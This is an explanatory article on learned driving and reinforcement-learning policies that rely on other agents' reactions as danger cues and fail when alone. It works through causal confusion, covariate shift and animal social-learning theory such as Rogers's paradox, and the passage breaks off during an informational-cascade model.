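# Learned policies that use other agents' behavior as a cue for danger and fail when alone

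## How a learned policy comes to watch other agents

In machine learning, a policy is the rule an agent (such as a robot, a car or a simulated character) uses to choose actions based on what it observes. In most current systems, the rule is a trained neural network. A policy that learns its task among other agents can learn to use their behavior as a sign of danger, so that it stops because they stop. This often works well, but if the policy has learned to respond only to the other agents' reactions and not to the hazard itself, it can't recognize the danger when it is alone. Parts of this problem appear in research on robot learning, autonomous driving and animal behavior, usually under different names.

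A car's driving policy might be learned from recordings of human drivers in a crowded city. At almost every red light in the recordings, other cars are already slowing or stopped. The policy learns to brake in such scenes, and on busy streets it brakes correctly. When the car approaches a red light on an empty road, its camera clearly captures the light, but the car drives through because no other cars are slowing.

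The car is an invented case, but real driving data have the property that causes its trouble. In *Interaction dataset of autonomous vehicles with traffic lights and signs*, Li, Bao and colleagues (2025) extracted more than 37,000 encounters with traffic lights from data recorded by the self-driving company Waymo. For stops at a light, they kept only cases in which the car was at the front of the queue, because they reasoned that drivers further back are directly influenced by the car ahead rather than the light. By that reasoning, a lane of eight waiting cars yields one clean example of stopping for a light and seven of stopping for a car. The filter doesn't measure what each driver responded to, and drivers further back can often see the light too. Still, a learner trained on all eight recordings cannot tell from the braking alone whether each driver was responding to the light or to a car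 ahead.

### Learning from an expert and learning from reward

The car in the example learned by behavioral cloning, which is imitation by prediction. Engineers record an expert, meaning the agent whose behavior they want to copy, and pair each observation with the action that the expert took at that moment. They then adjust the network until its predictions match the recorded actions. Codevilla, López and colleagues (2019), in *Exploring the Limitations of Behavior Cloning for Autonomous Driving*, use this objective, with a route command added to the observations:

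minimize over θ: Σᵢ ℓ(π(oᵢ; θ), aᵢ)

Here π is the policy, θ denotes the network's weights, oᵢ is the observation at time i, aᵢ is the expert's action at that time, and ℓ is a penalty that grows with the gap between the predicted action and the expert's.

The sum doesn't include the expert's reasons. Codevilla and colleagues, for example, collected data from an automated expert driver in a simulated town with 2.9 kilometers of road and 30 to 70 other vehicles. They recorded separately whether the expert was slowing for a pedestrian, a car or a traffic light, but the policy trained without those records. It received a camera image, its own speed and the route command, and had to reproduce the expert's steering, throttle and brake. On any frame where a red light and a stopped car appear together, a network that responds only to the car gets the same score as one that responds to the light.

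In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and changes its policy to earn more. It can learn to watch other agents if doing so increases its reward, even though nobody tells it to copy them. In *Emergent Social Learning via Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning*, Ndousse, Eck and colleagues (2021) trained agents to visit several goals in a hidden order, with a penalty for each mistake. Skilled agents were also present. Successful learners waited while a skilled agent found the order and took the penalties for its mistakes, then followed that agent. When the researchers removed the skilled agents, learners that had always trained alongside them held back from exploring.

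Ndousse and colleagues also call the skilled neighbors experts, so the word covers two roles. In the traffic example, different people fill these roles. The expert is the human driver of the recorded car, while the policy wrongly relies on the behavior of the surrounding drivers.

The problem appears under distribution shift, a difference between the situations a policy meets in training and those it meets in use. Imitation causes some shift even when the world stays the same. As de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine explain in *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (2019), the expert's actions determine which situations appear in training, but in use the policy's own actions do, and small errors can lead it into situations the expert never met. On the empty road, the surroundings have changed too. Testing the policy on held-out recordings would not have revealed the problem, because those recordings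 come from the same crowded streets as the training data.

Causal confusion occurs when a policy relies on something that accompanies the expert's action without causing it, such as a dashboard light that comes on whenever the driver brakes. Newer driving models still have this problem. Tang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) write in *CausalVAD* that current models that plan directly from sensor data use biases in their training sets as shortcuts. *Teaching VLMs What to Say, Not How to Reason* (2026) calls such shortcuts an open challenge for imitation-based driving.

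### Direct evidence and social cues

At the red light, the car has two possible sources of information. Direct evidence is what the learner can perceive of the hazard itself, here the color of the light. A social cue is another agent's behavior used as evidence about the environment, here a neighboring car slowing down.

Biologists draw nearly the same distinction between personal and social information. *Sequential phenotypic constraints on social information use in wild baboons* describes personal information as what an animal gains by interacting directly with its environment, and social information as what it gains by attending to the behavior of others. According to the study, personal information is usually reliable but takes time and effort to collect, while social information takes less of both but is more likely to be out of date. Personal information is somewhat broader than direct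 evidence because it also includes what the animal remembers from earlier experience, such as where it last found food.

The review *Social Information Transmission in Animals* defines social cues as information that an animal produces inadvertently during its normal activities. A driver who slows for a red light produces a social cue, whereas sounding the horn would be a signal. The driver isn't slowing to inform anyone, so there is no guarantee that the slowing means anything for the car in the next lane.

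### Absent, late and mistaken neighbors

A policy that relies on social cues can fail in three situations that are easy to confuse. A labeling method from driving research helps to distinguish them because it uses only the social cue. The method labels the state of the traffic lights in nuPlan, a large dataset of human driving from four cities. *Towards learning-based planning* (2024) describes how it infers that state from the way vehicles moved through each intersection.

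The nuPlan method labeled a light "unknown" when no vehicle was in view on its lane. A driving policy doesn't have that option, because it must set the throttle and brake at every moment. In the recordings from the crowded city, the expert nearly always drove on when no cars were slowing, so the network treats an empty road as safe to drive through.

*The others are present but have not yet reacted.* The nuPlan labels change slightly later than the lights do because drivers need a moment to respond. A policy that uses traffic as its cue has the same delay. The delay matters most when the learner has to act before any other agent has reacted to the hazard. Neighbors driving at a steady speed may even be worse than none, because steady traffic went with green lights in the training data. If two cars with the same policy were side by side as the light turned red, each car's steady speed would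 signal to the other that the way was clear.

Other agents can also mislead a policy when they are present. If a neighboring car runs a red light, a policy that relies on it may fail to stop. If the car stops for a reason that does not concern the policy, the policy may brake unnecessarily. *DriveFoundry* (2026), a project that improves driving models and their training data together, includes a training question about an SUV that suddenly stops in the next lane. The model answer lists a pedestrian, the red signal and a queue as possible explanations, and treats a hidden pedestrian as something to check, not as an observed fact.

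A solo test runs the policy on the same task with the other agents removed. It shows how the policy behaves on an empty road, but not how it would behave near agents that brake late or never.

### Dependence and conformity

A policy is dependent if it performs well with the social cue and badly without it, although direct evidence is available. The direct evidence has to be available because a policy can also fail when it has nothing to react to. If a truck hides a pedestrian from the camera, for example, we can learn little from a lone car's failure to brake about how it learned. The red lamp was visible, so that case meets the condition.

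Conformity is a different fault, in which a policy handles the hazard competently when alone but follows the other agents when their behavior suggests a different action. The two faults compare as follows in the traffic example.

| Scene at a red light | Dependent policy | Conforming policy |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbors brake | Stops | Stops |
| Road is empty | Drives through | Stops |
| Neighbors have not yet reacted | Drives on until they brake | May drive on until they brake |
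| Neighbors run the light | Drives through | Drives through |

A dependent policy never learned what a red light means, while a conforming policy learned it but lets a neighboring car's behavior override it. Either could follow a neighbor through a red light, so an engineer can clearly tell them apart only by testing the car on an empty road. To fix the problem, the dependent policy has to learn what the light means, and the conforming one has to get better at weighing the light against the neighbor's behavior.

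Biologists test for conformity by setting an animal's own experience against the behavior of a demonstrator. In *Goats favour personal over social information in an experimental foraging task*, 14 goats learned which side food was on and then saw another goat choose the opposite side. None followed a higher-ranking demonstrator, and two followed a lower-ranking one. Guppies can be more willing to follow others. In *Adaptive Trade-offs in the Use of Social and Personal Information*, Kendal, Coolen and Laland describe guppies that had learned to find food at a feeder behind an opaque barrier, out of sight of their companions. After watching a shoal eat at another feeder in open water, they went to the open feeder faster than fish that had seen no demonstration. Without the barrier, they could use their own knowledge and still see the shoal, and they kept to what they had learned. Because the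 animals in both studies already had relevant experience, the experiments test for conformity but not for dependence on others.

In *Social-spatial dependencies for learning visual navigation*, Govoni and Romanczuk (2026) trained simulated agents to find a hidden patch among other agents, then timed each one alone and again with another agent sitting on the patch. They used the difference between the two times to measure how much company helped or slowed the agent, and they call the slowing social distraction. Some of the trained agents were pure followers and barely left their starting point when alone. Taking longer alone is weaker evidence of dependence, since an agent may manage well alone and just go faster with help.

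A poor result when driving alone doesn't prove that a policy depends on other agents, either. Codevilla and colleagues tested their cloned drivers in an empty version of the training town. A policy with 10 hours of training data crossed 47% of the traffic lights on red, and one with 100 hours crossed 27%. The car in the example makes the same error. But the researchers gave no matching figure for streets with traffic, so the networks may have been bad at seeing traffic lights whether or not other agents were present.

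Training alongside other agents does not necessarily make a learner dependent on them. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference*, Keßler, Bautista-Salinero and colleagues (2026) let several types of simulated learner search for rewards beside an expert, then removed the expert. One type then performed worse than comparable learners that had never had an expert. The other types maintained their performance or kept improving, so the outcome depended on how each learner used what it observed.

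### Why watching others is often sensible

Some hazards can be detected only from other people's reactions. *People as Sensors* (2017) introduced the idea of treating other road users' actions as readings from an additional sensor, alongside cameras and laser scanners. A car braking sharply suggests an obstacle ahead of it, even one that nobody else can see, and *Multi-Agent Variational Occlusion Inference Using People as Sensors* (2021) uses this kind of inference to map hidden areas. In the simulations of *Behavior Planning of Autonomous Cars with Social Perception* (2019), an autonomous car drives beside a human driver who can see a pedestrian that the car cannot. A planner that ignores the driver's behavior must either be overly cautious or risk a collision, while one that uses it can revise its estimate of whether somebody is crossing.

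Watching other agents can also provide information in more cases than direct evidence does. By watching traffic, the nuPlan method recovered 5.2 times as many traffic-light states as a standard image detector, although nobody had tuned that detector to the nuPlan recordings. Kendal and colleagues review theory and experiments in which copying benefits animals when finding out for themselves is dangerous or slow, though they caution that some member of the group has to keep collecting accurate information first-hand.

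So the car failed on the empty road because its policy lacked a response to the red light, not because it used other cars' behavior as a cue. If the policy also responded to the light, other cars' braking would be useful additional information, especially about hazards outside the camera's view.

### Which studies bear on the question

Causal models can explain why training favors the social cue, but not how often real policies end up depending on it. Biological theory identifies when copying is advantageous, but for populations under natural selection. Experiments with no other agents show networks learning the wrong cue. Simulations that train an agent beside others and then remove the others come closest to a direct test, but their tasks mostly involve finding goals, with few hazards to avoid. Animal experiments can separate a follower from its group, but cannot fully control what it learned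 or inherited beforehand. Driving studies have realistic hazards, but traffic makes driving harder as well as supplying cues. The main policy of Codevilla and colleagues completed 97% of its trips in the empty training town and 42% in dense traffic, so a raw comparison of full and empty streets can hide dependence on other cars.

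## Why the cue is learned and why it fails: a causal model

The drivers in the crowded city stopped because the light was red, and the car's camera recorded the light. Training still produced a policy that responds to other cars, and a causal model with four variables can explain why. The hazard, H, is 1 when the light is red and 0 otherwise. The direct evidence, S, is here the color that the car's vision software reports. The neighbors' action, N, is 1 when they brake, and the expert's action, A, is 1 when the expert stops.

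In the model, H causes each of the other three. A red light makes the software report red, the neighbors brake and the expert stop. N has no effect on A, because this expert would also stop at a red light on an empty road. N and A are still correlated in the recordings because H causes both. The learner must predict A from S and N and never observes H.

*GABRIL* (2025), which presents a method for training imitation policies with data on where people look, points out that learning from demonstrations does not force a policy to rely on causes and ignore mere correlates.

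### Seeing the neighbors brake and making them brake

Suppose that the light is red in 20% of scenes, and that the neighbors react correctly 98% of the time, whether the light is red or not. When they brake, the light is red in 92% of cases. Now suppose that someone tells the drivers over the radio to brake, whatever the color of the light. The light would then be red in only 20% of the scenes with braking neighbors, the same as in any other scenes. If the expert stops exactly when the light is red, then:

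P(A = 1 | N = 1) ≈ 0.92

P(A = 1 | do(N = 1)) = 0.20

The first line describes what the expert does when we see the neighbors brake, and the second, with the symbol do, when we make them brake. De Haan and colleagues explain that setting a variable removes every arrow leading into it in the causal diagram. Making the neighbors brake therefore removes the arrow from H to N, so their braking carries no information about the light.

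An empty road has the same effect as do(N = 0), because there are no other cars to brake, whatever the color of the light. The light is red 20% of the time on the empty road, but it was red in only 0.5% of the recorded scenes without braking.

De Haan and colleagues model every shift in a policy's inputs as an intervention of this kind, and conclude that only a policy based on the true causes of the expert's actions keeps predicting those actions under every shift. Switching on the dashboard brake light by hand would not make the driver brake, but changing the traffic light would change what the driver does. *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) similarly describes the goal of cloning as predicting what the expert would do if we put the expert into a given state, which can differ from what the expert did when that state occurred on its own.

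By this standard S isn't a true cause either, because the software's report has no effect on the human driver. S stays useful on the empty road because the camera detects the light equally well without other cars. A policy based on S could fail in fog, which would make the light harder to detect.

### A worked example

Let S be right 90% of the time, and let the software's mistakes be independent of the neighbors' mistakes once we know the color of the light. Consider the scenes in which the software reports red and nobody brakes. Those with a red light make up 0.2 × 0.9 × 0.02 = 0.0036 of all scenes, and those without one make up 0.8 × 0.1 × 0.98 = 0.0784. Therefore:

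P(H = 1 | S = 1, N = 0) = 0.0036 / (0.0036 + 0.0784) ≈ 0.04

The same calculation for the other combinations gives this table.

| Software reports | Neighbors | Share of training scenes | Chance that the light is red | Best prediction of the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | Brake | 17.8% | 99% | Stop |
| Red | Drive on | 8.2% | 4% | Drive on |
| Not red | Brake | 3.4% | 58% | Stop |
| Not red | Drive on | 70.6% | 0.06% | Drive on |

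In all four rows, the best prediction is to do what the neighbors do, so S never changes the action. A policy that follows N agrees with the expert in 98% of training scenes, while a policy that uses only S agrees in 90%.

On the empty road, nobody is braking, so N = 0 and the car drives on regardless of what the software reports. It misses every red light. A policy that used only S would miss 10% of them and stop unnecessarily in 10% of the scenes without a red light. The difference looks small in an overall score because 80% of the empty scenes have no red light. The policy that never stops is right in all of those, so it scores 80%, against 90% for the policy that uses S.

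Neighbors only have to be right more than about 69% of the time for the failure to occur, because the best policy then drives on whenever N = 0. It copies them in all four rows only if they are right more than about 97% of the time. If they are right 95% of the time, for example, it stops only when the software reports red and the neighbors brake. Engineers who covered the light in busy scenes would see this policy's behavior change and might conclude that it had learned to stop for red lights, even though it would never stop on an empty road.

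A learner that outputs probabilities instead of a decision has the same problem. Suppose it is perfectly calibrated on the training scenes, so the light really is red in 4% of the scenes to which it assigns a 4% risk. When the software reports red on an empty road, the learner still outputs 4%, but the correct figure is 69%. Engineers could set the car to stop even at probabilities as low as 4%, which is worthwhile if missing a red light is at least 22 times as bad as stopping unnecessarily. The car would then stop on empty roads when the software reports red. But in traffic it would also stop whenever the software reports red and the neighbors drive on, which happens in 8.2% of scenes, and nearly all of those stops would be unnecessary.

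### Nobody braking and nobody there

The calibrated learner gets the empty road wrong because N = 0 covers two situations. Either other cars are present and driving on, which is good evidence that the light isn't red, or no cars are present, which is no evidence at all. A separate input can record whether anyone is there. If the training data also include empty roads, the learner can estimate the risk on them separately:

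P(H = 1 | S = 1, nobody present) = 0.18 / (0.18 + 0.08) ≈ 0.69

On an empty road, the policy then stops whenever the software reports a red light, and misses 10% of red lights. In traffic, it can keep using the neighbors. The calculation assumes that lights are red as often on empty roads as on busy ones, and that the camera works equally well on both.

The new input helps only if the training data includes empty roads. If the input has the same value in every recording, the data doesn't determine how the network will respond when that value changes. Without the input, empty roads would have to make up about 43% of the training scenes before stopping became the best response to a red report with N = 0.

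A network could learn from camera images to distinguish an empty road from one with moving cars, but doing so would barely reduce its training error. If 1% of the scenes show empty roads, a policy that never stops in them has an overall error only 0.1 percentage points higher than one that uses the light there.

### Confusion and missing coverage

In the model so far, the expert ignored the other cars, so the policy's reliance on them is causal confusion. But the expert may have watched its neighbors, as drivers further back in a queue often do. The diagram then has an arrow from N to A, and a policy that follows N relies on a true cause of the expert's behavior. It can still fail on an empty road, because the recordings never show the expert driving alone. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) lists this missing coverage among the reasons why learners depart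 from their experts, since a finite set of demonstrations may not cover the full range of variations in the task.

Recordings can't always show which problem a policy has. A driver who knows only what the software reports and what the neighbors do could stop with the probabilities in the table, such as 4% when the software reports red and nobody brakes, and 58% when it reports no red and the neighbors brake. Recordings of this driver would have the same statistics for S, N and A as recordings of the driver who responds to the light itself.

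Researchers could tell these drivers apart by making the neighbors brake at a green light and observing the expert. An expert who responds only to the light would continue, while one who watches the neighbors would usually stop.

The repair depends on whether the expert was responding to the light or watching the neighbors. If the expert was responding to the light, engineers could remove N from the inputs, and the policy would learn the right response to S for an empty road, though it would be less accurate in traffic. If the expert was watching the neighbors, removing N would produce the same policy, but the recordings wouldn't show whether the expert would drive that way when alone, so the engineers would need recordings of the expert on empty roads.

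Whether it is a mistake to rely on another car's behavior also depends on the hazard. In the version of the brake-light example in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, the cloned driver ignores the positions and tail lights of the cars around it. The danger is a collision with those cars, so the policy should use their behavior.

### Causal confusion or covariate shift

Researchers disagree about whether failures like these are a causal problem. The alternative explanation is covariate shift, in which the inputs to a policy change but the right action for each input stays the same. *Mitigating Covariate Shift in Behavioral Cloning via Robust Stationary Distribution Correction* (2026) describes covariate shift in imitation as a case where the demonstrations may come from an unusual mix of states, but the expert acts as it always would in each state.

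In *Feedback in Imitation Learning*, Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021) dispute the analysis of de Haan and colleagues. The supposed confounder in de Haan and colleagues' experiments was the previous state and action, both of which the learner could observe. Spencer and colleagues argue that a variable visible to both the expert and the learner isn't a confounder. With unlimited data covering every situation and a model flexible enough to represent the expert, cloning would recover the expert's behavior. They therefore attribute the failures to limited data or an overly restricted model, made worse by feedback from the policy's own actions.

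Their example is a car approaching a yellow light. In the recordings, a driver who was braking a moment ago is nearly always still braking, so the learner predicts braking from its previous action. Once it brakes by mistake, it uses that action as the input for its next decision and keeps braking. If a cloned policy makes errors at a rate ε over T decisions, this feedback can raise the worst-case total from about Tε to T²ε. For 100 decisions and a 1% error rate, the total rises from about one mistake to a mistake at every step.

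This feedback can't explain the failure on the empty road, because the policy's own actions didn't remove the other cars. The argument about limited data can still apply, depending on how good the direct evidence is. Suppose the software read the light perfectly. The learner would then observe everything that matters, and S and N would disagree only when the neighbors made a mistake, in 2% of scenes. The expert follows the light in all of them, so a flexible network with enough data would learn to follow S and stop on the empty road. But with 1,000 recordings, it would have only about 20 such scenes to learn from.

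When the software is right 90% of the time, H becomes a hidden common cause of N and A. More recordings of the same traffic would only make the estimate of the 4% more precise. Spencer and colleagues accept that hidden confounders cause failures even with unlimited data, so the two sides agree about this version of the example.

*Scalable Causal Imitation Learning* (Tagor, Li and Bareinboim, 2026) separates three sources of shift: the learner may enter situations that the data don't cover, a hidden variable may influence both the learner's observations and the expert's actions, or the environment may change. To isolate the effect of the hidden variable, the paper uses a task with a single decision, so that no earlier actions can influence that decision.

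In the task, a robot chooses between an exposed route, which succeeds only in calm weather, and a sheltered route, which succeeds 75% of the time. The wind blows in a quarter of the training runs, so the routes are equally good on average. The expert therefore takes whichever one it is facing. The learner can't directly sense which way it is facing and has only a compass, whose reading is reversed when the wind blows. A clone that follows the compass succeeds in 69% of the training runs, close to the expert's 75%. When the wind blows three quarters of the time, the clone's rate falls to 40% and the expert's to 58%. Always taking the sheltered route would succeed 75% of the time in both conditions.

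A common remedy for covariate shift is to give some training situations more weight. Tagor and colleagues prove that this can't help here, because following the compass is the best prediction of the expert for each possible observation. Reweighting doesn't help with the traffic table either. When the software reports red and nobody brakes, the expert drives on in 96% of the training scenes. Counting all the scenes with that combination ten times leaves the percentage, and therefore the best prediction, unchanged.

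The source of shift on the empty road depends partly on how the car represents that road. If the car records N = 0, the combination of a red report and no braking appeared in 8.2% of the training scenes, but its meaning has changed because N no longer depends on the light. If the car uses a separate value for "nobody present" that never appeared in training, the training data don't cover the situation.

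Both accounts apply when a learner treats its own past actions as evidence about something it cannot observe. *Deconfounded Imitation Learning* (Vuorio, Brehmer and colleagues, 2022) describes a driver who slows down because ice was forecast. A car that clones this driver without access to the forecast may treat its own high speed as evidence that there is no ice.

Vuorio and colleagues illustrate the error with a five-armed slot machine. The best arm pays out three times in four and the others one time in four. The expert knows which arm is best and pulls it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. A clone of the expert doesn't know which arm is best, so its first pull is random, but it treats that pull as if the expert had made it. If the arm doesn't pay, the clone's estimate that this arm is the best rises from 20% to 33% by their formulas, when it should fall to about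 8%. The correct calculation treats the pull as the clone's own action and counts only the outcome as evidence. Depending on the task, a learner can learn to do this from demonstrations alone, or must also explore or question the expert.

The disagreement continues. Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, write that under either name these failures remain a hazard, and that nobody has shown that a fix for one case works in another. They study a small network that corrects a robot's main policy by learning the difference between the policy's action and a human operator's. If the network receives the policy's action as an input, it can cancel that action exactly, and it must then learn the whole task itself. They prove that this cancellation is the exact solution of the training problem, so more data can't remove it, and they fix it by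 withholding that input.

### When the expert sees more than the learner

In the worked example, the expert always knows the color of the light, while the learner's software gets it wrong 10% of the time. Differences like this are common. Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, attributes them to incomplete logging of the environment and to the expert's knowledge.

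Weihs, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination*, call the resulting difference between the teacher's policy and the student's the imitation gap. They prove that a student that imitates perfectly learns an average of the teacher's actions over all the situations that look the same to it:

π_student(o) = E[π_teacher(s) | the student observes o]

Here s is the full situation, o is the part the student can observe, and E is the average. In the traffic example, these averages are the percentages in the table.

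A student that learns the average of a teacher's good actions can end up with a bad policy. Weihs and colleagues describe a game with four doors. The first gives 1 point but needs a code that players must find by trial and error. Of the other three, one gives 2 points and two take away 2 points each. The teacher knows which door gives 2 points and always opens it. The student sees three identical doors and learns to choose among them at random, for an average loss of two thirds of a point. Without a teacher, the best strategy would have been to find the code and take the 1 point.

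Other agents' reactions can help close this gap, as they can with a hidden pedestrian. Swamy (2022), in *Causal confounds in sequential decision making*, considers a car whose sensors miss a stop sign but that can infer from surrounding cars that it should slow down. Because this inference takes time, the policy needs a record of recent events. That record includes the car's own past actions, which cloned policies tend to repeat. Swamy recommends comparing the learner's own runs with the expert's during training. On an empty road, this car could detect neither the sign nor other cars' reactions, so driving on would not show that its policy depended on other cars.

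Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2021), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give an example in which seeing the neighboring cars fully makes up for not hearing their horns. A human driver reacts to car horns, but the learner has no microphone. The positions of the cars in front, behind and to the side determine when a horn sounds, so a learner that can see them all can match the driver perfectly. Without side cameras, it gets half the driver's reward whatever policy it uses.

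Sometimes the missing information is another car's behavior. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, consider a policy learned from drone footage of a highway. The human driver watches the tail light of the car in front, which the footage doesn't show. In their simplified version, the front car slows down half the time, and the driver accelerates exactly when it doesn't, always earning the full reward, α. The policy can learn from the footage only that the driver accelerates half the time, so it accelerates at random and earns 0.5α on average, no matter how much footage of this kind it learns from.

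Bareinboim and colleagues prove that cloning matches the expert's average reward if the learner sees all the recorded variables that the expert's decision depends on and no hidden variable influences both the decision and the outcome. When these conditions fail, cloning can still work, but the learner must use a selection of inputs that blocks every connection between action and outcome that runs through their common causes. In the traffic example, no selection from S and N does this, because the color of the light affects both whether the expert stops and whether stopping was right.

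A neighbor's braking can be a harmful input even when the neighbor is present. *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders* (Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim, 2022) tested this in a synthetic driving task based on highway recordings. The learner again couldn't see the front car's tail light, but it could see the front car's speed and whether a car on the left was braking. The left car's braking helped predict the expert's actions because it depended on the hidden tail light, but it also depended on the weather, which affected the reward.

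The clone that used both inputs earned rewards whose distribution was a distance of 0.29 from the expert's, where zero means the two distributions match. The clone that ignored the left car had a distance of 0.002. The weather influenced the first clone's choices through the left car's braking, but it had never influenced the expert's choices that way.

Limiting a clone to the inputs that the expert used can also make it perform worse. Bareinboim and colleagues generated 10,000 random models for each of several causal diagrams and measured the gap between the clones' reward and the expert's. In one diagram, using every available input increased the average gap from 0.04% to 0.13%. In another, using only the observed inputs that had directly influenced the expert increased it from 0.05% to 0.20%. The method that did well in both cases used the causal diagram to choose its inputs, but traffic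 recordings don't include such a diagram.

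## Theory of copying in animals: when following others pays

The cloned car follows its neighbors because their braking predicts what a recorded driver did. An animal has no recorded driver to match, so it should come to follow others only if following helps it survive and reproduce. Biologists have worked out when following should help, and how common it can become in a population before it stops helping.

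### When finding out for oneself is costly

An animal can learn whether a strange shape in the grass is a predator by walking up to it, but it may die doing so. If it runs when its neighbors run, it avoids that risk but sometimes runs for nothing. In 1985 the theorists Robert Boyd and Peter Richerson proposed the costly information hypothesis, which predicts that animals will use easily obtained information from others when first-hand information is too dangerous or demanding to get or use. Kendal and colleagues explain that the dangers can include injury, sickness and predation, and the demands can include time and energy that the animal could have spent on something else.

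How much an animal should copy also depends on how reliable each source of information is. Kendal and colleagues describe a model in which an animal uses an observation x to decide which of two environments it is in. If x is above a threshold d, the animal acts as if it is in the first environment, and if x is below −d, as if it is in the second. Between the thresholds, it is uncertain and copies others. An animal with this rule would still respond to a clear sign of a predator when alone, so it isn't dependent on its group.

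Other animals' behavior is a less reliable guide if conditions have changed since they learned it, or if they learned it somewhere else. Models predict the most copying when the environment changes at an intermediate rate. If it hardly changes, unlearned behavior works well enough, and if it changes very fast, copied behavior is soon out of date.

According to Kendal and colleagues, the best-supported strategy of this kind in animals is probably to copy others when learning alone is risky or takes a lot of time or energy. A recent result fits this hypothesis less well. In *Predation selection impacts social information use in guppies (Poecilia reticulata)*, Vila-Pouca, De Waele and colleagues (2026) found that guppies bred for surviving predators relied less on demonstrators than control fish did, though only in a low-risk task.

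### Rogers's model

Rogers (1988), in *Does Biology Constrain Culture?*, used an imaginary species to show that copying does not necessarily benefit a population, even when it takes little effort. The species' environment has two possible states, and a different behavior is right in each. The right behavior gives an animal a fitness (expected success in leaving offspring) of w + b, and the wrong one gives w − b. In each generation, a disturbance occurs with probability u, after which the two states are equally likely.

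Individual learners always find out the current state, but doing so costs them a share c of the benefit b:

w_I = w + b(1 − c)

Copiers adopt the behavior of a random member of the previous generation. If that animal was also a copier, the information is older still. When a share p of the population copies, the chance that the information is exactly t generations old is pᵗ⁻¹(1 − p), and the chance that no disturbance has occurred since then is (1 − u)ᵗ. Without a disturbance, the copied behavior is right and earns b. After a disturbance, it is right half the time and earns nothing on average. Rogers adds up these possibilities over all values of t, and reduces the benefit by a share s for any cost of copying:

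w_S = w + b(1 − s)(1 − p)(1 − u) / (1 − p(1 − u))

The first equation doesn't contain p, so an individual learner does equally well whatever the others do. A copier does worse as p rises. The two are equal when the share of copiers is:

p̂ = 1 − (1 − c)u / ((1 − u)(c − s))

Rogers plots an example with w = b = 1, c = 0.9, s = 0 and u = 0.8, which gives these values.

| Share of copiers | Fitness of a copier | Fitness of an individual learner | Population average |
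|---|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 25% | 1.16 | 1.10 | 1.11 |
| 56% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 75% | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.07 |
| All | 1.00 | – | 1.00 |

The first copier does well because almost everyone it could copy has sampled the environment, so it gets information one generation old without doing any sampling itself. Copiers then spread until they make up 56% of the population. At that point they do no better than individual learners, and the population is no better off than if copying had never appeared, a result known as Rogers's paradox. The population does slightly better on average when there are fewer copiers, but each copier then still has an advantage over individual learners, so copying keeps spreading until the population's gain is gone.

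When copiers make up 56% of the population, they are as fit as individual learners because they avoid the large fitness cost of learning. However, they are right only 55% of the time, barely better than guessing, while individual learners are always right. The environment changes unusually fast in this example. With slower change (u = 0.1) and a lower learning cost (c = 0.3), copiers would make up 74% of the population and be right 85% of the time, but average fitness would still be the same as without copying.

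A simulation in *The forces at hand* (2026) shows a similar conflict between individual and group. Individuals that relied more on others tended to have higher fitness (correlation 0.49), but a population in which everyone relied entirely on others had an average fitness of 16.8, compared with 19.8 for a population without copying. Between these extremes, the average stayed between 19.7 and 19.8, so a population's average fitness can stay high until almost nobody is sampling the environment.

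Rogers's thought experiment disproves the general claim that copying evolves only if it benefits the population, but it isn't evidence of how much real animals copy. Rogers also warns that the model is probably a poor guide to social behavior, where success depends on what others do. Fleeing in a group may be such a case.

### Producers and scroungers

Biologists who study foraging describe a similar balance between producers, which search for food, and scroungers, which take a share of what producers find. Scroungers do better than producers when scroungers are rare and worse when they are common, so a population settles at a mixture in which both do equally well. In Rogers's model, copiers scrounge the information that individual learners produce.

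Scroungers leave less food for the producers, whereas copying information takes nothing away from the animal being copied. *Why does individual learning endure when crowds are wiser?* (2020) traces Rogers's paradox to this feature of the model. Individual learners have the same fitness however common they are, and copiers must have that same fitness at equilibrium, so the population's average fitness returns to what it was before copying appeared.

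We can't tell from either theory whether a particular animal depends on copying. A population with 56% copying could include specialists that never sample the environment, or every animal could copy 56% of the time. Rogers's conclusions apply to both cases. But if the group disappeared, the specialists would have no way to detect a hazard, while the other animals could switch to sampling.

### Copying selectively and checking the result

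Rogers lists four things the model leaves out. In the model, successful animals are no more likely than others to be copied, and copiers don't prefer better behaviors. Animals also don't improve on what they copy or choose between copying and learning according to the quality of the available information.

According to *Symmetric conformity functions make decision-making processes independent of the distribution of learning* (2023), the paradox remains even if animals prefer to copy the fittest, or if they copy only individual learners. This may be because copying would still spread until there were too few individual learners left to find. With Rogers's numbers, a copier that always found one would have a fitness of 1.20, however many other copiers there were.

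Animals can do better if they copy only under some conditions. *Critical Social Learning* (Enquist, Eriksson and Ghirlanda, 2007) proposes a solution to the paradox in which an animal copies first, evaluates the result, and learns for itself if the result is poor. Suppose that every animal in Rogers's example did this, and that checking did not reduce fitness. Every animal would end up with the right behavior, so the next generation would copy a wrong behavior only if the environment had changed, which happens 40% of the time. Animals would lose 0.9 in fitness from learning only in those cases, and average fitness would be 2 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 1.64, well above 1.10.

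Checking is harder when the behavior is a response to danger. An animal that flees with its group may never find out whether there was a predator. If it stays because the others stay, it may not find out until the predator attacks. Some animals check before they act. *Social Information Transmission in Animals* reports that yellow-bellied marmots, for example, spend more time looking for danger themselves when the caller is unreliable. To do this, a marmot must recognize a predator without help.

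### An informational cascade

Unlike Rogers's copiers, which don't look at the environment, every animal in an informational cascade looks, but most disregard what they see. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) defines a cascade as a situation in which an individual's action doesn't depend on its private signal, which here means its own direct evidence.

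In a simple model, animals in a group decide one after another whether to flee. A predator is present half the time, and fleeing for no reason is as bad as failing to flee from a predator. Each animal has its own signal of whether a predator is present, which is right with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Each can also see what the earlier animals did, but not their signals. If the evidence is evenly balanced, an animal follows its own signal.

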